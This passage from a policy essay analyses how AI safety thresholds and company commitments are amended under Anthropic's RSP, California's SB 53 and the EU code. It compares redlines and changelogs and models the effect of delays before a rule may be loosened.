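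If the threshold followed the frontier automatically, nobody would have to find the time or courage to change it. Heim and Koessler would still let regulators override the formula, because it can't account for what regulators learn about risk.

California has a weaker arrangement. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's main definitions every year, including the $10^{26}$ threshold, and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The threshold is an obvious place to start, since Kaplan disclosed that most of this year's Claude models fell below it. Legislators can ignore the department's advice, but they will have to do so in public.

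A power to amend lasts only as long as the instrument that contains it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to update the order's compute threshold regularly, but President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025.

| Rule | Who can change it | Who can block the change | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's RSP | The company's board | Nobody outside the company | New text and a record of differences by the day it takes effect |
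| Powers of Anthropic's Trust | Trustees with the board or stockholders, or a supermajority of stockholders alone | A large enough minority of stockholders, if the trustees also object | Any amendment to the company's charter |
| EU compute threshold | European Commission | Parliament or Council | A published legal act |
| Definitions in SB 53 | California's legislature | The governor, by veto | Yearly recommendations and a public bill |
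| A company's framework under SB 53 | The company | Nobody | New text and a justification within 30 days |
| Montreal Protocol limits | Two-thirds of the parties, with majorities in both groups | A large enough minority, or half of either group | A proposal six months in advance |

#### Redlines and lists of changes

Outsiders who can't block a change can still criticise it if they know about it. The most complete record is a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. Zhu traced the redline for version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy in full, and it marked all five material changes. Someone who read only Anthropic's other accounts of the revision could clearly identify just three. The version history in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) mentions two clarifications that didn't significantly change the substance, and smaller edits for style and clarity.

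A redline doesn't show which edits matter, however, and for two of the five changes it didn't make clear whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker. Zhu therefore proposes a duty to list every material change and its direction, so that readers can check the list against the text. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes close to this. Signatories must reassess their frameworks at least once a year, explain in a changelog how and why they changed them, and send each update to the AI Office within five business days. But a company could satisfy both the changelog requirement and California's duty to publish a justification with a general remark that it has made its safeguards less prescriptive.

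Google DeepMind once defined a threshold for automated research as "substantially accelerating" progress, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024 rates. The next version of the threshold dropped the number and the dates and referred only to "historical rates", while DeepMind's announcement said it had sharpened its capability levels. A rule requiring companies to list their changes would have made DeepMind report that it had removed the number.

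So far, there is little sign that a duty to justify changes makes them easier to follow. Readers couldn't clearly identify 60% of the material changes in revisions completed before SB 53 took effect, and 67% in later ones. Zhu had only three revisions from before and five from after, too few to read much into the rise. More itemised accounts of the changes tended to leave fewer unidentified, while length helped less.

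A company that must list every edit might bury an important change among fifty trivial ones, or avoid useful edits because each would need an entry. The list would also miss commitments that weaken without an edit, such as a pledge that expires or a compute threshold that more capable models can stay under as training becomes more efficient. The list should therefore include expired commitments, and a scheduled review should check whether thresholds have become too weak.

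### Quick to tighten, slow to loosen

Most of these procedures treat tightening a rule and loosening it alike, although a mistaken loosening can do much more harm. In May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote in its policy just over a week before it put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect. The old text exempted the company from protecting model weights against only one group of insiders, highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new text extended the exemption to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a "minor revision" and published a redline, so anyone could see the change, but people had little time to object before the safeguards took effect.

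A rule could let a company tighten a commitment immediately but make it wait before loosening one. With a three-month delay, Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard in May or hold back its new model until August. If Karnofsky is right that the strict reading was unrealistic, the delay might have been a large burden for little benefit. But it would have given outsiders three months to argue about the proposed change.

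The right delay before a change takes effect depends on how long the pressure to loosen a commitment lasts. Suppose half of all proposals to loosen one would correct a real mistake, which does 1 unit of harm each month until the change takes effect. The other half come from temporary pressure, such as a rival's launch, and would do 20 units of harm if they took effect. The developer withdraws these proposals if the pressure ends during the delay.

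| Delay before loosening | Average loss if pressure lasts 2 months on average | Average loss if pressure lasts 12 months on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 4.6 months | 3.3 | 9.1 |
| 12 months | 6.0 | 9.7 |

A delay before a company can loosen a safety rule works well against a passing temptation, and the best length in that case is about 4.6 months. It does little against a race that lasts for years, because the company will still want to loosen the rule when the delay ends. Only someone with the power to refuse the change can then stop it.

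Someone also has to decide which changes count as loosening. This seems feasible, since the second coders in Zhu's study mostly agreed with Zhu about whether a change strengthened or weakened a commitment. Changes that do both are harder to classify, and Zhu counted them as weakenings. A one-way rule would probably have to do the same, or companies could avoid it by adding a small improvement to every loosening. A company that wanted the improvement immediately could make it separately.

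#### When tightening is the mistake

A stricter rule can also reduce safety. If Kaplan is right, a limit on pretraining would do this by pushing companies towards riskier methods. The interval between tests is another example. Anthropic's first policy required an evaluation every three months. In 2024 the company finished one three days late in order to improve the tests, then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Critics could reasonably object that models change a great deal in six months. But if the longer interval produced much better tests, it was safer than the stricter rule.

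If commitments are easy to tighten and nearly impossible to loosen, such mistakes accumulate. With a 10% chance each year of adopting a harmful restriction, a developer has a 65% chance of being bound by at least one after ten years. Developers would foresee this and stop experimenting. Suppose a new safeguard is equally likely to gain the developer 4 a year or lose it 6 a year, and a one-year trial would reveal which. If the developer can never drop the safeguard, it loses 1 a year on average, so a sensible developer won't adopt it. If it can drop the safeguard after the trial, it still loses 1 on average in the first year but then gains an average of 2 a year. Anthropic might not have tried its 14-day wait if it could never have ended it.

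The remedy is to let a developer or regulator tighten rules quickly but only for a limited time. Under American drug law, the government can place a new drug under the strictest controls for two years, extendable by up to one more, while it decides whether to make them permanent. After an incident, an AI regulator could likewise lower a threshold immediately for six months, then make the change permanent through the normal procedure if the evidence supports it. The emergency rule would lapse if the regulator missed the deadline. To prevent a lapse by neglect, the law could require the regulator to publish its decision before the six months ended.
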